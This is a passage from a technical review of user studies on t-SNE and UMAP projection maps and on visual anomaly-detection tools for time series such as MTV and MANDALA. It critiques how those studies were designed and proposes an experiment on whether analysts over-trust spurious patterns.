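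Xia and colleagues warn that if a projection splits one real cluster in two, a viewer may accept the halves as two real clusters. De Bodt and colleagues' review cites a 2025 study that found that people prefer eye-catching maps, and that the separation between classes influences this preference. t-SNE can exaggerate that separation, so an analyst who draws several maps and keeps the most attractive one may be favouring distorted maps.

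Experience also seems to affect how people judge maps. In a 2012 study that de Bodt and colleagues describe, novices preferred maps with gradual, continuous structure, while experts changed their preference to suit the dataset. Xia and colleagues add that in related work by the same group, experts were reasonably consistent judges of a map's quality, while novices disagreed widely. The novices' preference for continuous structure conflicts a little with the students' liking for UMAP and t-SNE, but Xia and colleagues had told the students to rank the maps by separation.

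Morariu, Bibal and colleagues (2021), in *DumbleDR*, asked people to pick out "good" and "misleading" maps of image datasets, and then used quality measures to predict their choices. A model trained this way can imitate human judgement with little effort. But if a misleading map looks convincing to most people, the model will learn to rate it highly.

### Searching for anomalies with other tools

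Researchers have also tested tools for finding anomalies in time series. Three of these tests involved real users, but none of the tools shows a map of a latent space.

*MTV* (Liu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2021) is a system in which a team reviews anomalies together. Algorithms flag unusual stretches, which appear on line charts, and team members tag them as "investigate", "problem" or "normal" and discuss them in comments. MTV uses t-SNE only to give each signal a single number. It sorts the list of signals by this number, so that signals with anomalies at the same time tend to appear together.

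Six experts from a satellite company tried MTV on 55 signals recorded over five years. They worked in their own time over 24 hours and divided the signals into four cases. The algorithms flagged 146 events and the experts added 45 more. At the end, 21% of events were still tagged "investigate" because the experts found them hard to explain. Many flagged events turned out to be gaps in the data that the software had filled in. In one of them, an expert saw an odd shape in a temperature signal, and a colleague switched to a finer time scale and recognised it as a flat stretch of repeated values.

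The 45 events the experts added suggest that they notice things the algorithms miss. But nobody knew how many of the 191 events were real faults, so the test cannot show whether MTV made the experts more accurate. The test also did not compare MTV with their previous method, which relied on thresholds and spreadsheets. All six experts praised the system, but they had helped to design it in regular meetings over three years.

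Liu and colleagues then tested MTV with 25 people with varied jobs, only eight of whom had experience of the stock market. The participants looked at the stock prices of three companies and a market index, and annotated 25 of the 27 events the algorithms had flagged, plus 11 they identified themselves. Two outside judges with at least three years' market experience considered 94% of the tags and 91% of the comments valid. Average ratings of the system as a whole were between 3.8 and 4.2 out of 5.

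The outsiders rejected only annotations that did not make sense, and participants could search the news for an explanation. High validity therefore shows that people can find a plausible reason for a jump in a share price, which is easier than finding the right one. Participants could also read one another's comments, and a few wrote nothing because they thought the existing comments were reasonable. One said that seeing others' comments increased their confidence. Liu and colleagues treat this as collaboration, but sharing comments could also spread a mistake through a team.

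In *MANDALA* (Suschnigg, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025), the user marks some cycles of a repeating process as normal. The program estimates how densely the normal readings fill the space of possible readings and flags readings in sparse areas. It then plots pairs of variables against each other, with the normal data in the background. The developers avoided dimensionality reduction for detection partly because they consider models that use it hard to interpret.

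Fifteen people, mostly postgraduates in computer science, tested MANDALA with simulated data from 75 flights of an aircraft engine. After a nine-minute video and five minutes of practice, they had a few minutes for each of four tasks. Thirteen completed the first part of the easiest task, which was to find flights whose anomaly scores passed a given threshold. The last task was to find the pairs of variables that deviated from normal in one flight. The paper gives both 12 and six as the number who succeeded, but six fits the discussion, which describes this task as the most challenging.

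If six is right, most participants failed at the kind of anomaly that makes multivariate data difficult, such as drivers switching from one car park to another, even though the tool plotted the variables directly. Participants still gave MANDALA a usability score of 75.6 out of 100, which the developers count as a B. Usability scores are therefore a poor substitute for counting errors. The developers had also planned a task on contextual anomalies, but dropped it after a pilot study because they could not explain the idea to participants in the video. They did not compare MANDALA with another tool because they wanted to explore how people used this one.

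Suschnigg, Mutlu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Exploration of Anomalies in Cyclic Time Series Data*, had earlier built a tool for engine tests that repeat the same cycle hundreds of times. It draws each cycle as a small circle, or glyph, and colours its segments by three anomaly scores. Clicking a glyph leads to a matrix of correlations between sensors or a ranked list of unusual sensors, and from there to line charts.

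Three engineers used the software in two-hour sessions to examine a test with 860 cycles and 480 sensor channels, while a visualisation expert operated it for them. Each session covered about 30 anomalies, and the engineers could confidently interpret 90% of them. Some were harmless, such as a temperature change caused by the building's heating, and others came from defective sensors. All three engineers chose the first cycle as their example of normal behaviour, but two sensors were not yet connected then, so they looked anomalous in every later cycle.

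These engineers had the expertise that the students in the other studies lacked, but the developers state that they did not measure the tool's performance. An engineer's confidence does not show that a judgement is correct, and the sessions covered only about a twentieth of the data, so nobody knows what the engineers missed. The developers describe how the tool could have revealed the fault that ended this test, but they already knew about the failure.

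There is less evidence on anomaly detection than on labelling, and it comes from tools without latent-space maps. No controlled study appears to have had people use such a map to search a recording for anomalies they did not already know about. The developers' own examples for DeepVATS and TimeCluster are still the main evidence for that use.

### Trusting the picture and judging the model

None of these experiments asked people to judge a model, for example by deciding from two maps which encoder had learned more about a series. There appears to be no controlled study of this for time-series models. Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues judged MOMENT's maps by eye, but they had made the maps themselves.

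Direct evidence on whether analysts trust projections too much is also missing. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* reviews published work and does not test analysts. It found that scientists use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, although specialised visual analysis tools more often use t-SNE and UMAP. The typical user of projections may therefore be at less risk from the distortions of t-SNE and UMAP than someone using a tool like DeepVATS.

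The most recent work on the problem, from August 2026, also involved no participants. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, argue that a single map encourages analysts to read too much into it. Their example is a UMAP plot from a study that aims to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The plot showed clear clusters coloured by self-reported race, and critics objected that it falsely implied race is biologically determined.

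Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. The number of visible clusters changed from run to run on some datasets, while on others the map hardly changed even though its structure was spurious. For example, random points from a three-dimensional normal distribution produced nearly the same dense and sparse patches every time. An analyst who checks a map by rerunning UMAP could mistake this consistency for proof that the patches are real.

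Nylund and colleagues propose adding a little noise to the data or leaving some points out, drawing many maps, and showing each dot's typical position and how much it moves. They tried five designs, including ellipses around each dot and lines that trace its movement. With 1% or 5% noise, the combined maps had fewer spurious patterns than single maps and scored about as well on standard quality measures. They leave it to future work to find out which design helps people interpret a map, so it is still unknown whether any of them makes analysts more careful.

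An experiment on over-trust in these maps would need to include some with no real pattern. Researchers could show analysts maps of random series and maps of series with planted anomalies, then ask what they see and how sure they are. One group would get a single UMAP map, another would get the map with a display of its uncertainty, and a third would also have the line chart. Counting false reports in each group would show how often people believe a spurious pattern and whether checking the line chart corrects them.
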